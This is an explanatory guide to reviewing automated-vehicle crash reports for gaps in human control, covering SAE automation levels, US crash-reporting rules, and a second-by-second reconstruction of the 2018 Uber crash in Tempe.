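# Finding gaps in human control of automated vehicles from crash reports

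## Who is meant to control an automated car, and what a control gap is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with a driving system of sensors, software and actuators that steers, brakes and accelerates for sustained periods, whether or not a person must supervise it. Investigators of crashes involving these vehicles often report that the car did not brake for something in its path and that the person supervising it did not react, or could not react in time. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues found this pattern in three widely reported crashes (*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, 2020). A Tesla ran into a truck's trailer in Florida in 2016, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and another Tesla hit a parked police car in California two months later.

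In all three cases the companies had given the person in the driver's seat a clear duty to stay attentive and step in if the system fell short. Calvert and colleagues doubted that people can reliably do this, and they called the mismatch between the duty and people's ability a gap in control. A reviewer has to know who was supposed to do what before they can find such a gap in a crash report.

### The automation levels

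The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Its J3016 classification has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Most of the levels differ in who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system fails |
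|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most, warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives, under set conditions | System | Person in the driver's seat, usually after a request |
| 4, high automation | Drives, under set conditions | System | System |
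| 5, full automation | Drives wherever a human driver could | System | System |

The most important boundary for crash review is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can follow a motorway lane for an hour without help, but its design requires the driver to watch throughout. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) explains that the driver has to cover events that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the website NewlyPossible.org, states the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

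At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must remain able to respond to a request from the system, much as someone can answer a telephone without listening for it. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At Level 4 nobody needs to respond, because the system itself brings the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by parking on the shoulder. Calvert and colleagues group Levels 1 to 3 together and give the driver the task of monitoring in all three, which does not fit Level 3. A reviewer who copied this grouping would fault a Level 3 user for looking away when the design allowed it.

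The levels describe features, not whole cars. One car may offer a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway function and a Level 4 parking function, and only the feature engaged at the time of the crash counts. The levels also describe intended roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a role as what a person is expected to do, which may differ from what they do, so a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The 2016 edition gives the example of a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep but still has the role of being ready to take over.

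Manufacturers assign the level, and SAE International states that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify it. A reviewer can therefore use the level to learn what the manufacturer meant the person to do, but not as evidence that the person could do it.

### The operating domain, and what is on the road in late 2026

Every feature below Level 5 works only under certain conditions. Its operating domain (or "operational design domain") is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed it for. The domain might be limited to a single military base, speeds under 25 miles per hour, or daylight. SAE International treats the level and the domain as separate, and holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both. Two Level 4 systems may be designed for entirely different conditions, though neither needs a person to take over.

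Calvert and colleagues wrote in their review that cars that never need a human driver were not yet on the roads. Robotaxis now operate without one, but only within limited domains. Waymo, the largest American operator, runs driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 Waymo cars operate in Los Angeles alone.

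That freeway ban shows how the limits on a system can change. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two incidents that the department cited. In one, three robotaxis entered a closed work zone on Route 101, and in the other, a robotaxi tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and said that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. A permit condition is not strictly an operating domain, which the manufacturer defines, but the effect is similar for a reviewer because a person on those test drives must again act when the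 system fails.

Tesla offers both driverless rides and a driving feature, sold as Full Self-Driving, that its customers must still supervise. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays a report by Electrek, quotes a company forecast that unsupervised use might become available to customers in the second quarter of 2027, but only in zones where Tesla's robotaxis already run. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that the company's two-seat Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas at the start of December 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla lacks the permits for driverless passenger service, people drive its ride-hailing cars.

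The record is less clear about when Tesla's Austin cars stopped having supervisors. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, reports that Tesla removed safety operators (people paid to supervise an automated vehicle and intervene if it fails) in January 2026. Yet in August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running on its own. Tesla counted nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September and announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December, but Kothari could not establish whether the larger figure included supervised driving. A crash report that calls a car a "robotaxi" therefore doesn't establish whether anyone was supposed to be supervising it.

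### Three levels of control

In everyday use, "having control" of a car can mean several things at once. SAE International discourages the word "control" because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it, and asks anyone who uses it to say exactly what they mean. A common way to do this follows J. A. Michon, who in 1985 divided the task of driving into three levels.

Strategic control covers deciding whether to make a trip, when, and by which route. Tactical control covers manoeuvres in traffic, such as changing lanes, overtaking or choosing a speed for the conditions. Operational control is the moment-to-moment steering, braking and acceleration, including corrections that keep a car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle. A commuter who picks the motorway, decides to pass a lorry and then brakes for a deer uses all three in turn. SAE International's levels divide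 the "dynamic driving task" between person and system. This task comprises tactical and operational control but not strategic control.

Calvert and colleagues concentrate on operational control because errors there immediately make the car move wrongly. They then show how little it explains. In an invented example, a Level 2 car approaches a fire engine stopped in its lane. The system steers and holds the car's speed until one second before impact, when the driver looks up and stamps on the brake, which disengages the system and gives the driver operational control. A reviewer who logs who was steering and braking at each moment can fill in every line, first with the system and then with the driver. The log would also have no blanks if the driver had never looked up, because every line would read "system".

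A review that covers only who held operational control would find no gap in almost any crash, because on paper either the driver or the driving system always holds it. The system can keep control or hand it back whether or not the driver is ready. In their summary of the three crashes, Calvert and colleagues put a question mark beside the driver's operational control in an emergency. The log doesn't capture that uncertainty, because it records who held the controls but not whether the holder could use them effectively.

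### What a control gap is

A control gap occurs when the driving system cannot handle a situation and the person expected to handle it lacks the capacity to do so. There is no gap while the system can cope, whatever the person's condition. A system that often needs help also does not create a gap if the person can provide it, because that is how its designers intended the arrangement to work.

A manual, contract or statute can give someone the duty to intervene, but not the capacity, which requires time, attention and knowledge. Calvert and colleagues include two kinds of knowledge, understanding what the system can and cannot do and having the practical skill to use it correctly. In the fire-engine case, the driver had the duty to intervene throughout. Whether there was a control gap depends on whether an ordinary driver, after a long stretch of uneventful watching, could have noticed the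 fire engine and stopped in time.

By this definition, a control gap exists before a crash and may never lead to one. A crash is also not proof of a gap, since Calvert and colleagues concede that the three accidents might have happened even if humans had been driving.

Reviewers can easily confuse a control gap with a technical fault. Suppose a camera fails on a Level 2 car, a warning sounds, and an attentive driver takes the wheel and pulls over. The car had a fault but no control gap, because the driver could handle what the system could not. A control gap can also occur without a fault. When a Level 1 or 2 feature briefly falls short because of limits inherent in its design, SAE International does not count that as a system failure. According to Calvert and colleagues, official reports described the systems in the Florida and Arizona crashes as working as designed or operating without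 faults. A reviewer who looks only for technical faults would pass over both crashes.

Driver misconduct is a separate category. Imagine a driver who sees a queue of stationary cars from 400 metres away, with a clear view and both hands free, but lets the system carry on in order to film what it will do. This driver could have intervened and chose not to. Real cases are seldom this clear. A supervisor who was looking at a phone has broken a rule, but Calvert and colleagues cite research in which people whose only task is to monitor lose awareness of their surroundings and become distracted. They regard this as inherent in human cognition rather than purely a choice. The finding "driver distracted" can therefore describe misconduct, a control gap or both, and the reviewer still has to ask how many careful people would have become distracted in the same situation.

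A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, or for which it is unclear who should be. Suppose a car injures a cyclist after an unforeseen interaction between two suppliers' software. If the driver followed every instruction, the engineers met their specifications, and the approving authority examined all the data it had, there may be nobody the cyclist can fairly blame. Control gaps often lead to responsibility gaps, but not always. For example, if a manager knew from trials that supervisors could not react in time and sent the cars out anyway, there is a control gap, but the manager is responsible for it.

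### Where the approach comes from

This kind of review is based on the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners worried that commanders might remain formally in charge of systems they could not effectively control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven developed a general theory of the idea in 2018. From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology applied the theory to cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. It starts from the assumption that people and institutions, not hardware and software, should remain ultimately in control of driving in mixed traffic, even when nobody is at the controls. The 2020 review by Calvert and colleagues, from the same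 project, applied the theory to crash reports.

### The steps of a review

A reviewer who begins with blame will tend to find that the driver should have been watching, which is true by definition at Level 2 and explains very little. The steps below therefore assess responsibility last.

1. Choose the records. Look for reports that identify the feature engaged and the role assigned to the person, and note what they leave out.
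2. Reconstruct the last seconds. Put what the system detected, what it did, any warning it gave and the person's actions on a single timeline.
3. Judge what a person could have done. Compare the time and information available with what people can manage after a spell of monitoring, not with what the manual demands.
4. Apply the two tests of meaningful human control: tracking, which concerns whether the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and tracing, which concerns whether at least one person both understands the system's capabilities and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.
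5. Decide what follows for responsibility and repair. Work out who should answer for the harm and which change to the car, the person's task or the operating domain would close the gap, then check whether it did.

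## Choosing crash reports and finding what they leave out

A single crash can produce half a dozen records, each written for a different purpose. Police look for an offence, a regulator looks for a defect in a whole model of car, and a company files to meet a deadline. Few of these writers ask whether a person could have intervened, so a reviewer needs a list of facts to look for before opening any files.

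### The facts a reviewer needs

Nine facts bear on whether a crash involved a control gap.

1. **System state:** which feature was engaged, and whether that changed in the last seconds.
2. **Operating domain:** whether the car was inside the feature's domain at the time.
3. **Visibility:** when an attentive person could first have seen the hazard.
4. **Detection:** when the system registered the hazard, and what it took it to be.
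5. **Warnings:** what the system showed or sounded, and when.
6. **Gaze and hands:** where the person was looking, and whether they were holding the wheel.
7. **Actions:** what the person and the system each did about the hazard.
8. **Instructions and training:** what the company had told the person to do, and how it had prepared them.
9. **Design decisions:** choices that shaped the person's task, such as how long the car lets a driver go without touching the wheel.

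A crash record should list separately when an obstacle became visible and when the system detected it. Suppose a stationary lorry is in plain view for ten seconds before impact, but the system detects it only in the last two. A driver who was watching the road had ten seconds to act, while a driver who was waiting for a warning had two at most. A record that gives only one of these times can make the same driver look careless or helpless, depending on which time is missing.

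### Who writes each record

| Record | Author | Trigger | What it covers about the person | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | Federal investigators | The agency's decision to investigate | Attention, actions, training, instructions | Speed; most crashes never get one |
| NHTSA defect investigation | The regulator's engineers | Signs of a defect across many cars | How drivers in general cope with the system | A full timeline of each crash |
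| Standing General Order notice | Manufacturer or operator | A crash that meets set criteria | Type of driver or operator, injuries | Gaze, hands, warnings, training |
| California collision report | Company testing the car | Damage, injury or death | Sometimes a take-over | Gaze, hands, warnings, training |
| Company statement | The company | The company's own choice | Whatever the company selects | Whatever it leaves out |
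| Police and court files | Officers, lawyers, witnesses | Police attendance, a charge or a lawsuit | Statements, sobriety, phone use | Often the car's own data |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates crashes to find their probable cause and recommend changes. It does not regulate cars or assign legal blame. It usually publishes its evidence in a docket, which can include interview transcripts, vehicle data and specialists' reports on human performance. The final report condenses this material, so the docket is the better source for details such as the exact wording of an instruction or the timing of a glance. The companies involved help gather the facts, and investigators may depend on a manufacturer to decode its car's data, but the companies take no part in the NTSB's analysis.

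The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and its defect investigations concern fleets more than single crashes. In March 2026 it moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving to a more advanced stage that covers about 3.2 million cars. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the system recognises when glare or dust has reduced its cameras' view and then warns the driver appropriately. Such an investigation can show that warnings fail across a whole fleet, which no single crash could establish, but it is less useful for finding out what one driver was doing.

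California's testing rules have required companies that test automated vehicles in the state to file a report within ten days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, 2020) lists the contents of these reports: the vehicles and their movements, the place and time, the conditions, the object struck, the injuries and damage, and a narrative. Weather and lighting became a field only in 2018. Any information about the test driver has to come from the narrative, which may contain little. In a report from September 2016, a car cut in front of the test vehicle, and the test driver took manual control and merged back into the right lane, where another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The extract in the paper shows that the driver took over, but not how long it took, whether a warning came first or where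 the driver had been looking.

In July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, began allowing police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car in automated mode appears to commit a traffic violation. These notices are another type of record, and they do not require a crash.

Police files are often based on what the driver told officers. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car with two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Digital Trends noted that nobody had independently confirmed that the system was active. Without confirmation from the car's logs, that claim rests on the word of a driver who may have a reason to blame the car. Police may also withhold this information. Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’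 crashes pile up in California* reports that North Carolina's highway patrol would not disclose whether the system was in use in a fatal wrong-way crash, although the driver had already been charged with driving while impaired.

Court files can contain much more information, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. However, lawyers gather such evidence to win a case, and a settlement may keep much of it from the public.

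### The federal reporting rules

The largest source of records is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, runs until April 2028 and sets two main reporting deadlines.

- **Five days after the company learns of the crash.** This applies to Level 2 systems and to Levels 3 to 5. The company must report if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, a tow-away is also enough.
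- **The 15th of the following month.** This applies only to Levels 3 to 5, and covers lesser crashes with expected property damage above $1,000. Damage below that amount still counts if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

A Level 2 car can hit a barrier and be towed away without the crash having to be reported, if no airbag deploys, nobody goes to hospital and nobody outside a car is struck. The same crash would have to be reported if the car were driverless.

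The 2025 amendment introduced the damage threshold, dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes and removed some fields from the form. It also ended most duplicate reports and no longer required companies to file updates when they had learned nothing new. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, adds that a company must pass on any new information it receives but doesn't have to look for it, so a manufacturer that never learns whether the driver was watching the road has no duty under the order to find out.

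Under the order, a company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. A crash would therefore appear in the data even if the driver took over 20 seconds before impact and then crashed under manual control. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between system and person and for confusion about which of them was driving. The window is sensible for catching possible control problems, but it means that readers cannot tell from the notice alone who was driving at impact.

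Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative. These are among the most useful parts of a crash report for judging human control. Without the version, a reviewer may not know which feature was on. If the narrative is withheld, the public report may contain nothing about the person, because the contents NHTSA lists for its public files don't include gaze, hands or training.

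Some crashes are never reported. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and many cannot send detailed crash data to the manufacturer, so the company may hear of a crash only if the owner reports it. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

The rules did not change in 2026, though several groups asked for changes. In May, NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form while it planned a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses or independent verification of companies' reports, arguing that verification would delay the notices and that it could investigate further where necessary. NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell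 & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### One notice and one full investigation

On the evening of 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it from behind and pushed it into a second lorry, and the crash was fatal. The news site Electrek later matched the crash to one of Tesla's notices, and TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports the notice's contents. The table compares this notice with the NTSB's 20-month investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

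| Fact | Public version of the Florida notice | NTSB's Tempe investigation |
|---|---|---|
| System state | "Verified Engaged"; feature version redacted | Data from the driving system |
| Operating domain | Redacted | Description of the permitted routes and conditions |
| Visibility | Absent | Investigators' assessment |
| Detection | Absent | Log of detections and classifications |
| Warnings | Absent | Log of alerts |
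| Gaze and hands | Absent | Video from a camera facing the operator |
| Actions | Car stopped, at 0 mph; nothing on the driver | Vehicle data and video |
| Instructions and training | Absent | Company documents and interviews |
| Design decisions | Absent | Company documents and interviews |

The Florida notice is compatible with quite different events. TechRadar mentions that the car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, or that the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill and the system then stopped the car. In the first case, a reviewer would ask whether an alert driver had time to get the car moving again. In the second, the driver could do nothing, and the reviewer would mainly ask why the system stopped in a live motorway lane. The notice does not contain enough information to choose between these reviews.

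The Tempe file has evidence under every heading, but some of it is firmer than the rest. Video of the operator shows directly where she was looking. Investigators have to judge when she could first have seen the pedestrian, based on the lighting and what they expect of an attentive person.

### A few deep reports or many thin ones

NHTSA estimates that a company needs about two hours to compile and submit a notice, and it expects more than 9,000 initial reports a year. Notices are therefore far more numerous and more recent than the NTSB's reports. They are good for counting crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year, 82 of them while its car was stopped, and that more than 80% had caused no apparent injury. Notices can also reveal crashes that the public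 had not linked to automation. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones of this kind. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further cases that November.

Even simple counts need care, because companies fill in the form differently. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that, in the notices for Levels 3 to 5, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise, another robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search for "None" among the crashes of 2021 to 2024 returned 455 from Waymo and one from another company.

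The narratives can also leave out facts that companies recorded elsewhere on the same form. Of 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, Jang found at least 237 whose narratives never mentioned the police. If a narrative does not mention a warning, a reviewer should therefore enter "unknown" rather than "no warning".

The NTSB investigates only a few crashes in depth, often fatal or novel ones, and the cars may have changed by the time it finishes. The three crashes that Calvert and colleagues reviewed can show how control gaps arise, but not how common they are. Even thousands of crash notices would not show how common the gaps are, because they leave out the times a person stepped in and prevented a crash.

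A single crash with a full investigation is usually better for judging a control gap. Notices are more useful for finding candidate crashes and for checking whether a problem seen in one full investigation turns up again. Researchers can sometimes build a fuller record by matching a notice to a police report and a court file, as Electrek partly did for the Florida crash. The match can be uncertain because NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day.

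### Preliminary findings and company accounts

Early crash reports can be wrong about what the operator was doing. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Tempe crash, from May 2018, repeated the operator's statements that she had been monitoring the system's display and that neither of her phones had been in use before the crash. The final report established that one of the phones had been streaming a television programme. If she had looked away from the road only to monitor the display, she would have been doing part of her job, which would point to the way Uber had designed that job. Because of the streaming, a reviewer has to consider misconduct as well.

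The NTSB replaces its preliminary reports with final ones, but a company may never update its notice. NHTSA expects companies to update only about 9% of their Level 2 reports, so the public file often never contains more than what the company knew in the first five days.

A company's account can mislead even when every statement in it is true. After a Tesla driver died in a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, the company said that he had received several warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB's preliminary report confirmed the six seconds but added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash and that the car had detected his hands for 34 of the final 60 seconds. Tesla's account suggests that he ignored repeated warnings, but the added details are compatible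 with a driver who held the wheel on and off and wasn't holding it just before the crash.

The same problem affects official notices, because the companies write the narratives. Jang used a language model to determine from these narratives which vehicle had struck the other. The points of contact recorded on the forms showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how the companies framed the crashes, although some of it may be due to model error. Omissions can be more serious, as when Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

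A reviewer can note beside each fact whether it came from vehicle data decoded by the manufacturer, video that investigators have watched, a driver's statement or a company's summary. If the only source for the person's behaviour is a company that could be liable for the crash, or a driver who could face charges, the entry should stay provisional until a second source supports it.

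## Reconstructing the last seconds before a crash

After choosing the records, the reviewer puts the last seconds before the crash on a single timeline. Written accounts usually describe the car first and then the driver, which makes it easy to miss, for example, that a warning sounded only after braking could no longer help.

### How to build the timeline

The reviewer sets impact as time zero and converts every other time into seconds before it. The records may run on different clocks, so it helps to align them using an event that appears in two of them, such as a sharp turn of the steering wheel in both the cabin video and the vehicle data. The timeline has four parallel rows, for the hazard, the driving system, the warnings and the person, with the car's speed above them. Most of the entries come from the list of nine facts, but the hazard row also needs the object's position at each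 moment. The reviewer again marks gaps in the records as "unknown".

The reviewer then marks the last moment at which the person, the system or a warning could still have prevented the crash. For braking, the reviewer can calculate this moment. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* at deceleration *a* stops in *v/a* seconds over a distance of *v²/2a*. Without braking, it would cover the same distance in *v/2a* seconds, half the stopping time. A car that needs two seconds to stop must therefore start braking at least one second before it would otherwise hit the object. The real limit is slightly earlier because brakes take a moment to reach full force. A warning must come earlier still, by the person's reaction time.

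### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, which was designed to handle the whole route. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The times below come from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

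| Seconds before impact | 6.0 to 4.0 | 3.9 to 2.7 | 2.6 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 0.3 | Last 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | 44.3 mph at 5.6 | 44.8 mph at 3.9 | 44.6 mph at 2.6; 43.8 mph at 1.5 | 43.2 mph at 1.2 | 40.5 mph at 0.2; 39 mph at impact |
| **Hazard** | In clear view at 5.6, about 350 feet ahead | Has just entered the left lane at 3.9 | Partly in the car's lane at 1.5 | In the car's path | Struck |
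| **Driving system** | "Vehicle" at 5.6; "other" at 5.2; "vehicle" at 4.2 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | "Bicycle" at 2.6; "other" at 1.5 | "Bicycle" on a collision course at 1.2; holds back braking | Plans a gradual slowdown at 0.2 |
| **Warnings** | None | None | None | None | Alert sounds at 0.2 |
| **Operator** | Looks down at about 6.0 | Looking down | Looking down | Looks up at about 1.0 | Steers left at 0.02 |

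The car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, which the system had planned 3.6 seconds before impact, and not in response to Herzberg. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the collision.

The system detected Herzberg early but could not predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a "goal" based on its classification. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably follow that lane. Each time Herzberg's classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the left lane, without entering the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but by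 1.2 seconds before impact she was too far across for that.

At this point a one-second delay began, which Uber called "action suppression". The system waited before braking if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a sharper increase in braking than the system allowed. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay started. After the second had passed, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

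Some of these details changed between the preliminary and final reports. Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary finding that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact and was "not designed to alert the operator". The final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds and included an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. A reviewer who relied on the earlier report would have omitted the alert from the warnings row.

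### When the crash could still have been prevented

To judge whether the operator could have avoided the crash, a reviewer needs to know when an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg. She becomes visible in the video from the car's forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much further than is visible in the video. They established that nothing blocked the operator's view from 5.6 seconds before impact.

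However, the car was still coming out of a curve at 5.6 seconds, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond the lanes they are travelling in. The investigators accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point. By 3.9 seconds the car was on the straight, about 243 feet from the point of impact, and she was within the area that drivers normally scan.

A common error is to measure the operator's time to react from an event in the system's log. Measuring from first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, adds 1.7 seconds that an attentive driver might not have been able to use. If the count starts when the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it leaves out 2.7 seconds that such a driver did have.

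The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. That deadline fell about two seconds before impact and seems to allow for the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from 44 mph, so it is cautious. The method above puts the limit at about 1.1 seconds before impact, or slightly earlier to let the brakes reach full force. The operator looked up about one second before impact, too late by either calculation. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

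To stop in time, the driving system had to start braking earlier than the person did, because Uber had limited how quickly it could increase its braking. At the permitted rate of 5 metres per second cubed, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 0.71 g. Within those limits the car would have needed about 137 feet to stop, so the system had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. It detected the emergency one second too late to do so. The one-second delay that followed used up most of the remaining time in which harder braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

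The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's set-up switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A car can sometimes avoid a collision by slowing down without stopping, so a reviewer should not assume that a crash was unavoidable once it was too late to stop.

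Volvo's simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally. The NTSB also lists 43 mph as the top speed for the equipment's pedestrian function, slightly below the car's speed when the warning would have sounded. A separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general result: a standard XC90 driving at the same speed either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

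### Tracing each row back to earlier decisions

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down 23 times in the final three minutes before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. A review that stops there leaves out the earlier company decisions that made the outcome depend on one person's attention. To find them, the reviewer can extend each row back by months and ask which entries would have been different if the company had decided otherwise.

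Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After a new tablet made recording easier, Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies such as Cruise used two people. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to watch television, and the investigators also thought that having a second operator reminded the first of their responsibilities. However, a second person busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg either.

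Each Uber car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in this crash, who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance award. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Occasional checks of old recordings might have revealed a habit of looking down, but they would not have interrupted that glance. An alarm that responded to her gaze could have sounded that evening, and Uber installed one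 after the crash.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company had trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore knew to expect such pedestrians, but it had not designed its software to anticipate them. It later changed the software to allow for them and to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had made several changes by then, so the simulation does not show which mattered most.

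Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and had chosen not to alert the operator when the one-second delay began. The second decision probably mattered less, because an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left almost no time to react. In simulation, Volvo's warning came more than a second earlier.

The central reservation had decorative brickwork that looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central reservation, so it is unclear whether a different surface would have kept her off the road. They also found that she had taken enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement.

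Several of these decisions stemmed from how Uber managed safety. Its self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess risk. That responsibility fell to the head of operations, who had other duties and lacked experience in safety management. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

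Some of Uber's failings do not help explain the crash. The company often failed to follow its own drug-testing policy and never tested this operator, even after the crash. This was poor management, but investigators found no sign that she was impaired, so better testing would not have changed the timeline.

### The Xiaomi crash

The second case is much less well documented. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three students died. The roadworks had closed the car's carriageway and diverted traffic into the opposite lanes. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 feature for motorways.

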